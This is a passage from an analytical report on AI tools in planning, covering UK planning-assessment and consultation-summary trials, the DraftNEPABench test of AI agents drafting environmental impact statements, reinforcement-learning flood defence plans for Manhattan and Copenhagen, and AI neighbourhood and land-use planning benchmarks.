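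Larter and Thacker's *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (2026), a Google DeepMind announcement, reports the main result so far, a cut in assessment times of "up to 58%". Urbanist Architecture notes that the government applies the figure to "key planning tasks", while Google describes it as a reduction in the average time officers spend assessing home improvements. An "up to" figure is a maximum rather than an average, so it is unclear how much time a typical council saved. The government's and Google's accounts both come from organisations building or paying for the tool.

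The cut also applies to officers' working time, which is only part of the wait. Suppose an officer does five hours of work on an extension that takes eight weeks to decide. A 58% cut saves about three hours, but the neighbours still need time to comment, and the architect may still have to redraw a window. The wait will shorten by weeks only if the application spends most of that time in a queue for an officer, which may well be true in a busy council. The government wants decisions in four weeks instead of eight, but the early results do not show that any council has reached that target.

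The results that Urbanist Architecture describes don't include an error rate, a count of appeals or any measure of whether decisions got better or worse. These measures matter because an officer may miss what the tool has left out. The officer can look up a policy that PlanAssist misquotes, but a report that never mentions an Article 4 Direction can still look complete, and automation bias makes the officer less likely to check for one.

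The longer trial could measure this, at least for home extensions, if each council randomly assigned similar applications to officers with and without PlanAssist. Independent planners who did not know which officers had used it could then check the reports for missed restrictions and poor reasoning. The councils could also count how many refusals applicants overturned on appeal. The London Assembly's planning committee is still investigating how London boroughs use AI, according to the Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026).

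### PlanAI: summarising replies to a local plan

A local plan sets out where a district will allow new homes and workplaces for years to come. Residents, developers and public bodies can comment on a draft, and officers must group and summarise the comments. Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool built a tool called PlanAI for this task. In its first trial, PlanAI cut the time needed to analyse the comments from around 18.5 hours to about 16 minutes, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026).

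Five more planning authorities then began testing PlanAI on their own consultations. They recorded how long earlier consultations had taken to summarise by hand, and their officers are checking whether the AI summaries capture what people wrote, according to MHCLG's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026). The check is useful because a summary can cover the main themes accurately and still omit the most important reply. For example, if 300 people object to traffic and one engineer explains that the site floods, the engineer's reply may matter most to the plan.

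Even if PlanAI works perfectly, it changes only an early stage of the work. The officers still have to decide how much weight to give the traffic and the flooding, and where else the homes could go.

### PermitAI: drafting environmental impact statements

American agencies are using document tools on larger projects. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency must study a project's environmental effects before approving it. For a major project, it must write an environmental impact statement that explains why the agency wants the project, compares it with alternatives, and describes the site and the likely effects on things such as water, wildlife and traffic.

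PermitAI, a programme at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, builds AI tools for environmental reviews. One of them, SearchNEPA, lets federal staff use plain language to search more than 140,000 documents from over 50 years of reviews, according to the laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). The laboratory also worked with OpenAI to test whether AI can write parts of an environmental impact statement.

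#### How the test worked

*DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, describes 102 drafting tasks from 22 published impact statements. Nineteen experts who had worked on such statements created the tasks. For each task, an expert chose a published section, listed its source documents, and wrote instructions for drafting it again. The sections averaged 1,266 words and six references.

One task was to describe land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory for a statement on the disposal of surplus plutonium. The instructions required five paragraphs and specified what each should cover, including the lights visible from outside the laboratory at night. The expert also wrote a rubric, a list of marking criteria such as whether the draft gave the right acreage for each part of the site. Markers compared the draft with the published section and scored it on each criterion from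 1 (missing or seriously flawed) to 5 (fully correct and complete).

The researchers tested three language models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two set-ups. In the simpler one, a retrieval system searched the reference documents for relevant passages, and the model wrote the section from those passages. In the other, the model worked as a coding agent, a program designed for software development that can open files, run commands and work through a job in steps. The agent made a plan, searched the documents itself, took notes, wrote a draft and checked it against the instructions.

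Each system wrote five drafts of every section. The same three language models then each scored every draft five times. For 25 of the tasks, the experts who wrote them also scored one draft from each agent.

| Model and its coding agent | Retrieval system, marked by AI | Coding agent, marked by AI | Coding agent, marked by experts (25 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Codex CLI | 2.41 | 3.27 | 3.19 |
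| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini CLI | 2.21 | 2.90 | 3.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 2.22 | 3.75 | 4.10 |

#### What the scores mean

All three models did better as agents. The models were the same in both set-ups, so most of the gain probably came from letting them search, plan and revise. An agency disappointed by a simple retrieval system could therefore get a much better result without waiting for a better model.

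Using AI models to mark AI drafts is a weakness, because a model might favour its own work. But all three markers put Claude Code first, including the two from rival companies. An OpenAI employee co-wrote the paper and OpenAI's agent did not win, which also makes the ranking more believable. The experts also put Claude Code first, although they preferred Gemini CLI to Codex CLI and the AI markers did not. The experts' scores are probably a little too high, because they saw only the draft that the AI markers had rated highest out of each agent's five.

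The systems wrote more clearly than accurately, so a reader who judges a draft by how professional it sounds will trust it too much. The retrieval systems scored over 4 for clarity but less than 2 for accuracy, with many facts wrong or missing. The agents narrowed this gap but did not close it. Claude Code, the best agent, averaged 4.54 for clarity and 3.47 for accuracy from the AI markers, although the experts gave it 4.12 for accuracy on their smaller sample.

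The agents did not score lower on sections that experts expected to take people longer. Acharya and colleagues suggest that these tasks may have come with clearer structure and more context, which helped the agents. But the experts commented that the agents were more reliable on simpler descriptions, such as the current air quality at a site, than on sections that required closely combining data or exercising analytical judgement. Those more difficult sections of an impact statement often matter more to the decision.

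Individual drafts varied widely in quality. Reviewers judged several of Claude Code's drafts at least as good as the published section. Some of Codex CLI's drafts needed so much revision that an expert could have written the section faster without AI.

#### How much time it might save

The agents took 8 to 14 minutes per draft on average, but an expert still has to check the result. The 19 experts estimated that the agents could save 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time (OpenAI, 2026). The paper doesn't report a timed comparison of people drafting with and without an agent.

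If five hours is 15% of the work, the whole subsection takes about 33 hours, and the expert still does 28 of them. OpenAI also expects that approval times for federally reviewed projects will eventually fall "from months to weeks". A 15% saving in drafting time could not achieve that by itself. If a review lasts three years and drafting takes one of them, the saving would bring approval forward by less than two months. The rest of the reduction would have to come from much better tools, or from changes to the surveys, consultations and legal checks that take up the other two years.

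#### The limits of the test

The experts did some of the hardest work before the agents started by choosing the sources, deciding what the section should cover and writing the criteria for success. A real review starts with none of this done, so an agency has to decide which species to survey, which alternatives are reasonable and whose evidence to believe. Leaving out the right alternative at this stage can mislead everyone who reads the statement, however well an agent drafts the rest.

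Outdated sources also caused problems. OpenAI warns that models may not point out when documents are incomplete, inconsistent or out of date unless told to. Some agents did find newer information online, but the AI markers took off points because it did not match the older published section. The researchers told the expert markers to accept newer information where appropriate. A low accuracy score therefore sometimes reflected an outdated answer key, although the experts' comments show that the agents also made many real mistakes with data and citations.

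The rubrics did not fully test whether a statement would survive a legal challenge, and the researchers did not have markers grade the published sections anonymously alongside the AI drafts. The scores therefore measure how close the agents came to an existing answer, not whether an agency using the agents would write better statements than it does now.

By December 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had replaced the tested models with much stronger ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Agents using the new models would probably score higher on the same tasks, so the results are best read as a minimum for what AI can now do. People would still have to say what the project is for, and an agency would still have to give the model access to reliable surveys.

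### A climate assistant for cities

CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental reports from companies and governments, launched a tool in June 2026 that is closer to long-term planning. Its Adaptation & Action Explorer combines data on climate hazards with reports from more than 1,000 local and regional governments in 80 countries. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, provided engineers for the six-month project.

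*New Google-backed AI tool aids climate planning* (Andrews, 2026) reports that a city official can ask the tool's AI assistant which hazards are becoming more common in the region, or which measures would most help vulnerable residents. The assistant answers from CDP's data instead of the open internet, so the official can see where an answer came from. The assistant is still a test version, and CDP intends it to support experts' judgement.

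An official in a small city who is planning for heatwaves could use the assistant to find out in minutes what fifty cities with similar summers have done. But the reports mainly show what governments say they have done or plan to do. If forty of those cities planted trees, that would not show that trees saved more lives than cooling centres or better-insulated homes. Answering the question about vulnerable residents would require data on deaths and illness before and after each measure, and the same data from similar cities that did not adopt it. CDP has described checks on the tool's accuracy, but Andrews reports no trial of whether officials who use it choose better measures.

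### Would the time saved improve harder decisions?

These trials indicate that AI tools can speed up the handling of documents, and probably the assessment of routine applications, provided that people check the results. They provide little evidence about choices that last for decades, because none tested whether a tool helped anyone choose a better flood barrier, power line or site for a new town. Even DraftNEPABench, which used statements about large projects, tested how well the agents described a project, not whether it should go ahead.

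Supporters of these tools can reasonably reply that a tool could improve long-term decisions without being used to make them, by saving planners time. MHCLG wants PlanAssist to free officers for complex cases, such as large housing schemes. A planner who spends less time copying policies into reports about loft conversions could visit a flood-prone site or question a developer's traffic forecast.

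The size of this benefit depends on how much time the routine cases take now. According to the government's press release, home improvements make up nearly 70% of planning applications, while MHCLG's blog gives a similar figure for their share of officers' workload. The two shares probably differ, because a loft conversion takes far less work than a new estate. A 58% saving in the time spent assessing home improvements would free about 41% of officers' time if those cases take 70% of their hours, but about 17% if they take 30%. A council short of money might also use the saving to leave posts empty, and the hard cases would then get no more attention than before.

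Councils could find out by recording how many hours officers spend on each type of application before and after they adopt PlanAssist. If the hours on large schemes rise, councils could then check whether decisions improve, for example whether fewer appeals succeed, councils approve fewer homes against flood advice, and fewer schemes stall because someone missed a constraint. Faster decisions on large schemes would also be welcome, but they would not prove that officers had examined the schemes more carefully.

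The twelve new councils are joining the trial in three groups, so researchers could compare those already using PlanAssist with those yet to start. They will need that comparison because new national rules on which applications go to elected committees took effect on 31 October 2026, the day Google DeepMind announced its results. If waiting times fall everywhere next year, the new rules may be the cause.

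Some of the records already exist. In *Improving the Accuracy of Housing Supply Data from Planning Applications* (2026), Badii, Datta and Kulka describe a dataset of about 19 million applications to 400 authorities, covering more than twenty years. They plan to use it to study where delays occur, how schemes change and how many permitted homes get built. The dataset could provide the baseline by showing how large schemes fared before PlanAssist. MHCLG is also consulting on a mandatory standard for application data (MHCLG, *Data-driven development management*, 2026), which should make later comparisons easier. Councils would still have to record officers' hours themselves, and start doing so before the tool becomes routine.

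## Can a learning algorithm plan flood defences better than a fixed plan?

Unlike the document tools, some programs have learned to choose which flood defences to build and when, in simulations of Manhattan and Copenhagen that run to 2100. In the Manhattan simulations, the learned plans cost less than fixed ones. But much of the saving probably comes simply from being able to change the plan, which the Thames and Dutch plans already allow without machine learning.

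### How a program learns when to raise a wall

The studies use reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. Imagine a city behind a sea wall, where planners reconsider the wall every ten years. To learn when to raise it, the program needs four things:

- The state is what planners know at each decision, such as the year, how far the sea has risen and how high the wall is.
- The actions are the choices open to them. They can raise the wall by half a metre or a metre, wait, or move people out of the lowest streets, which planners call retreat.
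- The score is the total cost of building and flood damage, which the program tries to keep low. Princeton Engineering's *AI technique boosts climate change defenses* gives an example. A $10 million wall that lets through $50 million of damage costs $60 million in all, so it scores worse than a $30 million wall that lets through $15 million.
- The simulated futures are thousands of possible versions of the coming century, each with its own rise in sea level.

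The program has to practise in a simulation because it learns from its mistakes. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026), a study of 14 sea gates on Denmark's west coast, rules out learning on the real gates for this reason. The program would also learn very little from a real sea wall, with only seven or eight decisions by 2100. The gate program plans at most three days ahead and learns a new strategy whenever a new weather forecast arrives, so its operators soon find out whether it works, but planners who follow a learned rule for a sea wall may wait decades to find out.

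At first the program acts more or less at random. In Q-learning, a common method that the Danish gate study also uses, the program keeps an estimate of the total future cost of taking each action in each state. After every simulated decade it calculates a new figure:

new figure = cost in this decade + 0.74 × lowest estimated cost from the next state onwards

The 0.74 comes from the discount rate, the yearly rate at which planners reduce the weight given to future costs and benefits. At 3% a year, a cost ten years away counts 74% as much as the same cost today.

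Suppose the simulation has reached 2050, the sea has risen by 30 centimetres, and the program estimates that waiting will cost $8 billion in the long run. It waits, and floods cost $0.5 billion over the next decade. The sea also rises quickly, so the cheapest course from 2060 onwards is now estimated to cost $12 billion. The new figure for waiting is 0.5 + 0.74 × 12, or about $9.4 billion. A single simulated future could be bad luck, so the program moves its old estimate only, say, a tenth of the way towards the new figure, to $8.14 billion. If waiting keeps turning out badly, the estimate climbs until raising the wall looks cheaper. The program then usually raises the wall in that state, but occasionally tries something else in case its estimates are wrong.

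Other methods adjust the chance of choosing each action directly, and the Copenhagen researchers used one of these. Either way, training produces a rule that gives an action for every state. For 2050, an invented rule might look like this:

| Rise in sea level by 2050 | Action |
|---|---|
| Less than 20 cm | Wait |
| 20–35 cm | Raise the wall by half a metre |
| More than 35 cm | Raise the wall by a metre and start buying out the lowest streets |

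This is an adaptive plan. In the Thames and Dutch programmes, people set such thresholds through analysis and judgement, while here the algorithm finds them by simulating the consequences. A learned rule can also respond to several measurements at once, such as the sea level, how fast it has risen recently and the condition of the wall. Such a rule would be hard to work out by hand.

The program learns the probability of a fast rise from the simulated futures, so nobody has to specify it directly. If the sea rises fast in 40% of them, the program will in effect treat a fast rise as 40% likely. The researchers choose that share, so experts who disagree about the probabilities will still disagree about the rule.

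### Manhattan: when to raise a sea wall

After Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in 2012, planners proposed a chain of flood defences around lower Manhattan, known as the Big U. Some sections are under construction and others are still being planned. Kairui Feng, Ning Lin and colleagues used the project as a test case in *Reinforcement learning–based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation* (2025), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They simulated planners who make a decision every ten years until 2100, using the sea level observed so far and roughly 80,000 scenarios of future sea levels.

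The researchers compared the learned rule with several existing methods. One is the static method that, according to Princeton Engineering, New York and other coastal cities use now. Engineers take the historic 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year, add a projection of sea-level rise, and build the wall once. In another method, the city raises the wall in stages, following projections of climate change.

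PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, groups the alternatives to reinforcement learning into three types in its summary of *Reinforcement learning–based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation*. Static optimisation looks for the best single design. Dynamic programming starts from the last decision and works backwards to find the best action at each earlier one. Bayesian approaches start with probabilities for different futures and revise them as evidence comes in.

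| Expected saving | Moderate emissions | High emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned wall compared with the rival methods | 6–36% | 9–77% |
| Further saving from adding retreat and accommodation | 5% | 15% |

Accommodation means letting some water in and limiting the harm, for example by flood-proofing homes. In the combined plan, people leave the lowest areas, a wall protects higher ground further inland, and buildings in between are adapted to flooding. If the closest rival's plan costs $100 million under moderate emissions, a 6% saving followed by a further 5% saving brings the cost down to about $89 million. Under high emissions, the two savings bring it down to about $77 million. The second saving comes from comparing the combined plan with the learned wall alone, so it shows that a wider choice of measures helps, but not that reinforcement learning combines them better than another method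 would.

The learned rule also reduced the cost of the worst outcomes, which are unlikely but cause very large losses. A wall built once for a one-metre rise leaves the city exposed if the sea rises by two metres. Under the learned rule, planners can add height if the sea rises faster than expected. The rule also limited losses when planners started with mistaken beliefs about the climate, because later measurements could correct those beliefs.

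Robert Kopp, who co-wrote the study, explains in Golugula (2025), *The Most Cost-Effective Approaches to Protect Against Rising Seas Are Flexible, Adaptable*, that planners who build only once risk either enormous damage or wasted money. In a 2024 preprint of the study, Feng and colleagues add that preparing for the worst is more beneficial when the strategy is adaptive. This is probably because an adaptive plan lets pessimistic planners take early precautions and stop if the sea rises slowly, instead of paying for the whole high wall now.

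The static method is a simplified version of current practice. The other methods in the comparison are methods of calculation, and none is an adaptive plan that engineers worked out with landowners and funders, as on the Thames. The reported saving depends heavily on what the algorithm is compared with. *Tuning deep flooding risk with adaptive strategy* (2019), an early paper on the same idea for New York, reported a saving of 20–40%, but only against traditional design methods. Michael Oppenheimer, another author of the 2025 study, expects the benefit to vary from place to place.

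### Copenhagen: thousands of small decisions

In 2011 a cloudburst flooded many of Copenhagen's streets and caused about 6 billion kroner (€805 million) of damage. Protecting streets from rain takes many small projects in different places instead of one long wall. *Artificial Intelligence for Climate Adaptation* (Costa, Vandervoort and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Manhattan method would work poorly for this because it allows a decision only once a decade and becomes too slow when there are many choices.

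The program plans for 29 zones of the inner city from 2024 to 2100. Each year, in each zone, it can do nothing or choose one of seven measures: planters that absorb rain, soakaways (pits that let water drain into the soil), storage tanks, or one of four kinds of paving that let water through. There are about 4 × 10^2016 possible plans, so no computer could check them all.

For each year, the simulator's rainfall model draws one day's rain from the Danish Meteorological Institute's projections. A flood model uses the height and surface of the ground to work out where the water collects. A transport model then sends about 84,000 trips through the flooded network, nearly four-fifths of them on foot. People slow down in shallow water and take another route if it is quicker. Cars stop when the water reaches 30 centimetres, and bicycles stop at 20. Finally, the simulator puts a price on damaged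 roads, delays and cancelled trips. The learning algorithm tries to minimise these costs plus the cost of building and maintaining the flood defences.

The researchers trained the program separately for three climate scenarios, with these average results in billions of kroner:

| Climate scenario | Road damage, delays and cancelled trips | Building and maintenance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 9.0 | 1.8 | 10.7 |
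| Intermediate | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| Severe | 7.8 | 3.5 | 11.3 |

The totals here are the sums of the separate costs. The totals printed in the papers are ten times as large, which looks like a mistake. In the severe scenario, the program spends almost twice as much on protection as in the mild one, and the remaining disruption costs less. In the intermediate scenario, 57% of the measures it chooses are soakaways and 28% are planters, and it puts most of the storage tanks in the central zones.

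#### Weak baselines

*Learning long term climate-resilient transport adaptation pathways*, the team's January 2026 paper, compares the learned plan with only two alternatives, doing nothing and choosing measures at random. It reports that the learned plan cuts total costs by 22% compared with doing nothing and by 408% compared with choosing at random. No cost can fall by more than 100%, so the second figure presumably means that choosing at random costs about five times as much as the learned plan. If the first figure is calculated the same way, doing nothing costs 22% more than the learned plan, so the plan saves about 18%, or some 2.4 billion kroner over 77 years.

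The paper compares the algorithm with doing nothing and with choosing measures at random. It calls these conventional baselines, but city engineers don't choose drainage works at random. Beating inaction shows that some of the measures are worth their cost, and beating random choice shows that timing and location matter. An engineer who put storage tanks where water already collects might also have beaten both baselines.

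The March paper adds a comparison with a stronger method, Bayesian optimisation. This standard search method uses the plans it has tried to estimate how well untried ones will score, then tests the most promising. The full problem is too large for it, so Costa and colleagues used two smaller versions. Reinforcement learning did 0.6–1.7% better with 10 zones and five years of decisions, and 2.7–3.1% better with 29 zones and ten years. The researchers ran each test only three times, and in the smaller version the lead was about as large as the variation between runs.

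The researchers expect the learning algorithm's lead over Bayesian optimisation to keep growing as the problem gets larger. They are probably right, because Bayesian optimisation works badly when there are very many choices. But a larger lead would not show how close the learned plan is to the best possible one.

Another of their experiments suggests that the learned plan can fall well short of the best one. To see what happens when planners expect the wrong climate, they tested the rule learned for each climate scenario in the other two. They conclude that rules learned under pessimistic assumptions are more resilient, but their results suggest the opposite. In the severe scenario, the rule learned for severe rain cost about 11.3 billion kroner, while both rules learned for milder rain cost just under 11 billion. The best plan for severe rain would cost no more on average than any other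 plan, so the training must have failed to find it, at least in that scenario. A good human plan might also have beaten the learned one.

Neither paper tests the method against the city's own plan for cloudbursts, or against an adaptive plan drawn up by an expert. Such a test should be possible, because the researchers worked with Copenhagen Municipality and have already built the simulator. They could enter the city's planned works and run both plans through the same storms with the same budget. They would also need a broader score, because the present one covers damage to roads and trips that begin and end in the inner city, but leaves out flooded homes, shops and basements, which a city's plan also has to protect.

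Costa and colleagues describe the tool as a way to explore possible plans, and do not want cities to assume that the plan it produces is the best one. They suggest, for example, that it could report how often the best choice is to build a given measure in a given zone before a given year. Used this way, the tool does the work of an analyst, and a drainage engineer can check whether its suggestion makes sense for the actual street.

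### How much of the gain comes from flexibility?

This example separates the value of a flexible plan from the value of machine learning. A coastal town can spend £10 million now on a wall that will be high enough however fast the sea rises. Or it can build a low wall for £6 million and, if the sea rises fast, raise it in thirty years for another £5 million. The probability of a fast rise is 0.4 and the discount rate is 3%.

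At that rate, £5 million in thirty years is worth 5 ÷ 1.03^30, or about £2.06 million, today. The town pays it in only 40% of futures, so the expected cost of the low wall is 6 + 0.4 × 2.06, or about £6.8 million. That is about £3.2 million less than the high wall. Part of the saving comes from discounting, but at a discount rate of zero the low wall would still save £2 million on average, with an expected cost of £8 million.

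The town can do this with a tide gauge and a calculator, without machine learning. A learning algorithm could help if the warning were unclear, for example because a few stormy years can look like the start of a fast rise. Suppose a simple trigger, such as a fixed sea level, misses one fast rise in five, while a learned rule that combines several measurements misses one in ten. After each miss, the town raises the wall too late and suffers a flood in thirty years' time that costs £40 million, equivalent to about £16.5 million today.

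| Plan | Expected cost today |
|---|---|
| High wall now | £10.0 million |
| Low wall, raised on a simple trigger | £8.1 million |
| Low wall, raised on a learned rule | £7.5 million |

The learned rule saves £2.5 million compared with the high wall, but the simple trigger alone saves £1.9 million, so machine learning adds only about £0.7 million. Without the simple trigger as a comparison, the whole £2.5 million would appear to come from the algorithm.

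The Manhattan study compares the learned rule with some flexible alternatives, so its results can be used to estimate roughly how much of the saving comes from machine learning rather than flexibility. The wording suggests that the savings of 6–36% under moderate emissions and 9–77% under high emissions are ranges across the alternatives. If so, machine learning accounts for a saving of at most about 6% and 9% respectively, which is the saving over the strongest alternative. The true figures could be smaller, because even that alternative may have been less flexible than the learned rule. The savings at the top of each range are over the weakest alternative and include the benefits of both flexibility and the algorithm. A city that still builds once for a single projection could gain a lot by switching, but it could probably get much of that gain from an ordinary adaptive plan.

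Flexibility may explain very little of the program's lead in Copenhagen. Costa and colleagues say it beat Bayesian optimisation because it can adapt as events unfold, while Bayesian optimisation produces a fixed plan. But within each scenario the simulator draws every year's rain independently, so a very wet year doesn't help predict the next. In the simulator, crews also repair roads fully after every flood. Waiting therefore provides no useful information, so the best fixed schedule should do as well as the best adaptive rule. The lead of 0.6–3.1% is more likely to come from a better search through the possible plans, which is a real benefit of machine learning, though a small one in these tests.

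Manhattan differs from Copenhagen because a fast rise in sea level by 2050 makes a high sea level in 2100 more likely, so planners benefit from monitoring it. The simulator would have to leave the climate scenario unknown at the start and let the program infer it from rainfall to give Copenhagen's planners the same advantage. The researchers list this kind of updating as future work.

Studies that don't use machine learning also find that flexible plans save money. Penn State's *Coastal management model plays long game against rising tides* describes a model that uses dynamic programming and updates its recommendations with tide gauge data. It may recommend a small wall at first, or no action until the sea reaches a certain level. Ashmita Bhattacharya, one of the researchers, says this reduces the costs of construction, maintenance, flood damage and environmental harm compared with a static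 plan.

The idea has a longer history in finance, where an option is the right to buy something later at an agreed price. "Real options" analysts apply the same reasoning to the right to build something later. *Investing in climate change adaptation and mitigation*, a review of such work, describes studies in which Woodward and colleagues assessed British flood defences over the next 100 years. They treated low, medium and high emissions as equally likely, and found that building flexibility into the investment raised its net benefit.

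Conventional methods can handle large problems too. *The economically optimal mix and timing of coastal adaptation in Europe* (2026) plans for the continent's coastal floodplains until 2150. For each floodplain separately, it looks for the sequence of measures with the lowest total discounted cost of construction, maintenance and expected flood damage. The Manhattan study scores plans in a similar way, but this method uses no machine learning.

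Bhattacharya, Sharma and colleagues (2025) list another adaptive method, direct policy search, which tests many versions of a decision rule and keeps the one that performs best. The rule can be as simple as "raise the wall by half a metre whenever the sea comes within a metre of the top", where the program chooses only the two distances. Planners can explain a rule like this at a public meeting. The rule would also be a hard baseline for a learning algorithm to beat, because both would respond to the same measurements and the algorithm's only advantage would be a more complicated rule.

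Such a test might still favour reinforcement learning. Dynamic programming must consider every combination of sea level, wall height and other conditions, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as planners add places and measures. Reinforcement learning can concentrate on the situations that arise in its simulations and use what it learned from similar ones. It is therefore most likely to be worth using where many decisions affect one another, as with drains across a city. For a single barrier with a few possible heights, simpler methods may find an equally good plan.

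### Will anyone raise the wall in time?

A flexible plan saves money only if someone carries out the later steps. In the town's case, the low wall is £3.2 million cheaper on average, and raising it late matters only in the 40% of futures with a fast rise. The low wall is therefore the more expensive choice on average only if the delay adds more than 3.2 ÷ 0.4, or about £8 million in today's terms, in each of those futures. This is equivalent to about £19 million of flood damage in thirty years' time.

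A serious flood in a town could easily cost more than that, so the choice depends on how reliable the town's institutions are. If acting late leads to a flood costing £40 million in thirty years' time, the low wall is better as long as the chance of being late is below about 48%. For a £100 million flood, the chance must be below about 19%. These limits are the same whether the town misses the warning or sees it and fails to act.

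There are good reasons to expect delays. *A yearly maximum sea level simulator and its applications*, a study of Stockholm, assumes that a sea wall starts to protect a settlement only ten years after the sea reaches the level that triggers the decision to build it. Rasmussen, Kopp and colleagues (2021), in *The political complexity of coastal flood risk reduction*, find that environmental laws, divided responsibilities and conflict over where to build complicate large flood defences in the United States. Kopp and his co-author Oppenheimer later worked on the Manhattan study.

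Governments also have limited experience with adaptive plans. *Adaptive Planning Approaches for Coastal Climate Adaptation* (Valente and Pinho, 2025) notes that researchers have tested them in several cases but that few official coastal plans use them. The Thames and Dutch programmes are therefore unusual, and neither has yet had to replace a major storm surge barrier under its plan. There is little evidence on whether governments keep such promises for thirty years or more.

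A high wall built today does not depend on a future council to raise it, and it also has an advantage when raising it later would be expensive. The real-options review describes work by Kind and colleagues, who used 500 scenarios of river flooding and favoured building a large capacity at the start when a project has high fixed costs and few chances for later changes. A town that would have to buy land, close a harbour and win a court case every time it raised its wall might reasonably build a high one at the start.

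Researchers could include such delays in the simulations by making the program wait a random time, perhaps between 5 and 25 years, from each decision until the wall is ready. They could base the range on how long past projects took. The program would then probably learn to act earlier or build higher at the start. If the delays were long enough, it might choose the high wall immediately, and the town would not need an adaptive plan. The same test would show how much money a government could save by speeding up its own decisions, which may be more than it would gain from a better algorithm.

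## Can AI choose land uses and infrastructure projects better than planners?

A sea wall has one main job, so a program can score it by adding up building costs and flood damage. Choosing where to put a school, a forest or a railway is harder to score because people want many different things from the same land. Researchers have built programs that lay out neighbourhoods and recommend changes in land use, and Hong Kong's government uses software that flags public works projects that may be going wrong. Of these, only the neighbourhood program was tested against professional planners. It scored higher than they did on the measures it was trained to improve, but the task left out landowners, existing businesses and residents' opinions.

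### A program against eight designers

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, tested their program on two neighbourhoods in Beijing, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, of about four square kilometres each. The roads and most of the homes stayed where they were. The program had to place a fixed number of schools, hospitals, clinics, offices, shops, recreation centres and parks, and any land left over became open space. The plans received two scores between 0 and 1:

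- Service measures how many homes are close to what residents need. For each of five needs (education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment), it takes the share of residential blocks within 500 metres of a suitable facility, then averages the five shares.
- Ecology measures how widely the plan spreads the benefit of parks and open space, counting the area that each one serves.

Suppose a neighbourhood has ten residential blocks. Eight are near a school, six near a clinic, seven near an office, nine near a shop and five near a recreation centre. The service score is the average of 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.7.

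The program used reinforcement learning, like the flood defence programs. It placed one facility at a time and got a score only when the plan was complete. At first it put facilities of the same type next to each other. After more than a million practice plans, it had learned to spread them out.

Eight experienced designers from Britain and China did the same two tasks with ordinary design and mapping software. The supplement to *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* gives each designer's scores:

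| Neighbourhood and measure | Program | Best designer | Average designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huilongguan, service | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Huilongguan, ecology | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Dahongmen, service | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Dahongmen, ecology | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

No designer matched the program on both measures. The one who tied with it on service in Huilongguan scored only 0.40 on ecology there. The average designer in Huilongguan beat two simpler programs on service: a rule for spreading facilities out (0.60) and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its best attempts (0.57).

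The contest still favoured the program, because it had been trained using the exact formula that scored the plans, while the designers relied on experience and intuition. Designers would probably have scored closer to the program if they could have watched both scores change as they moved a clinic across the map. The contest also didn't include road design, which the program did only in an invented square neighbourhood, where it was compared with other algorithms.

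### Language models as planners

Zheng's program had to train for about two days on each neighbourhood. Newer systems use language models, which can read a description of a task they have not seen before. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CityPlanner*, gave theirs a folder containing map data, a list of permitted actions, the rules and a program that scores plans. The model writes a plan, runs the scoring program, reads the errors and tries again. The researchers built 5,670 tasks from maps of Chinese cities. In each one, a system had to assign land uses, choose new road segments or find sites for charging stations. These are the average scores on the largest tasks, using the best method of each kind:

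| Method | Land use | Roads | Charging stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPlanner | 0.451 | 0.704 | 0.397 |
| Conventional search | 0.451 | 0.690 | 0.392 |
| General language model | 0.370 | 0.527 | 0.381 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.280 | 0.307 | 0.194 |

CityPlanner came first in eight of the nine combinations of task and size, but its leads over conventional search in this table are smaller than the variation between runs. Its main advantage may be convenience, because a specialist has to adapt a conventional search to each new kind of task, while the language model can read the new instructions.

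Reinforcement learning came last in this study, although it had easily beaten a conventional search in Beijing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. Zheng's program practised over a million times on the neighbourhood it was planning, while the programs in this study had to plan places they had not trained on. A city choosing software should therefore test several methods on its own problem. No human planners took part, so the study doesn't show whether any of these systems would do better than a human planner.

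In another of the team's experiments, between 17% and 28% of a DeepSeek model's site plans obeyed all the rules, depending on the task, when the model could only reason in words. When it could run the scoring program and correct its mistakes, at least 95% did.

#### Tests of planning knowledge

Other researchers have tested what language models know about planning. *UrbanPlanBench* (2025) used the standards of China's qualifying exam for planners, and most of the models of the time fell short of the pass mark, which roughly corresponds to the top 10% of human planners. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, put 405 questions to 25 models, in American and Chinese versions. They sorted the questions into five levels of thinking:

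| Level | What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Pick the one correct statement | 89.6% |
| Understand | Pick every correct statement | 55.3% |
| Apply | Work through a planning scenario | 76.2% |
| Analyse | Decide whether a claim is true | 81.8% |
| Evaluate | Supply the right technical term | 37.9% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that models are good at broad analysis but lack the practical wisdom of a professional. The scores may reflect the types of question more than the models' practical wisdom. Guessing gets half of all true-or-false questions right, while one wrong choice can spoil an answer that needs every correct statement. One of the "evaluate" questions describes a city with several centres and requires the name of the theory, "multiple nuclei model", which a planner with excellent judgement could forget.

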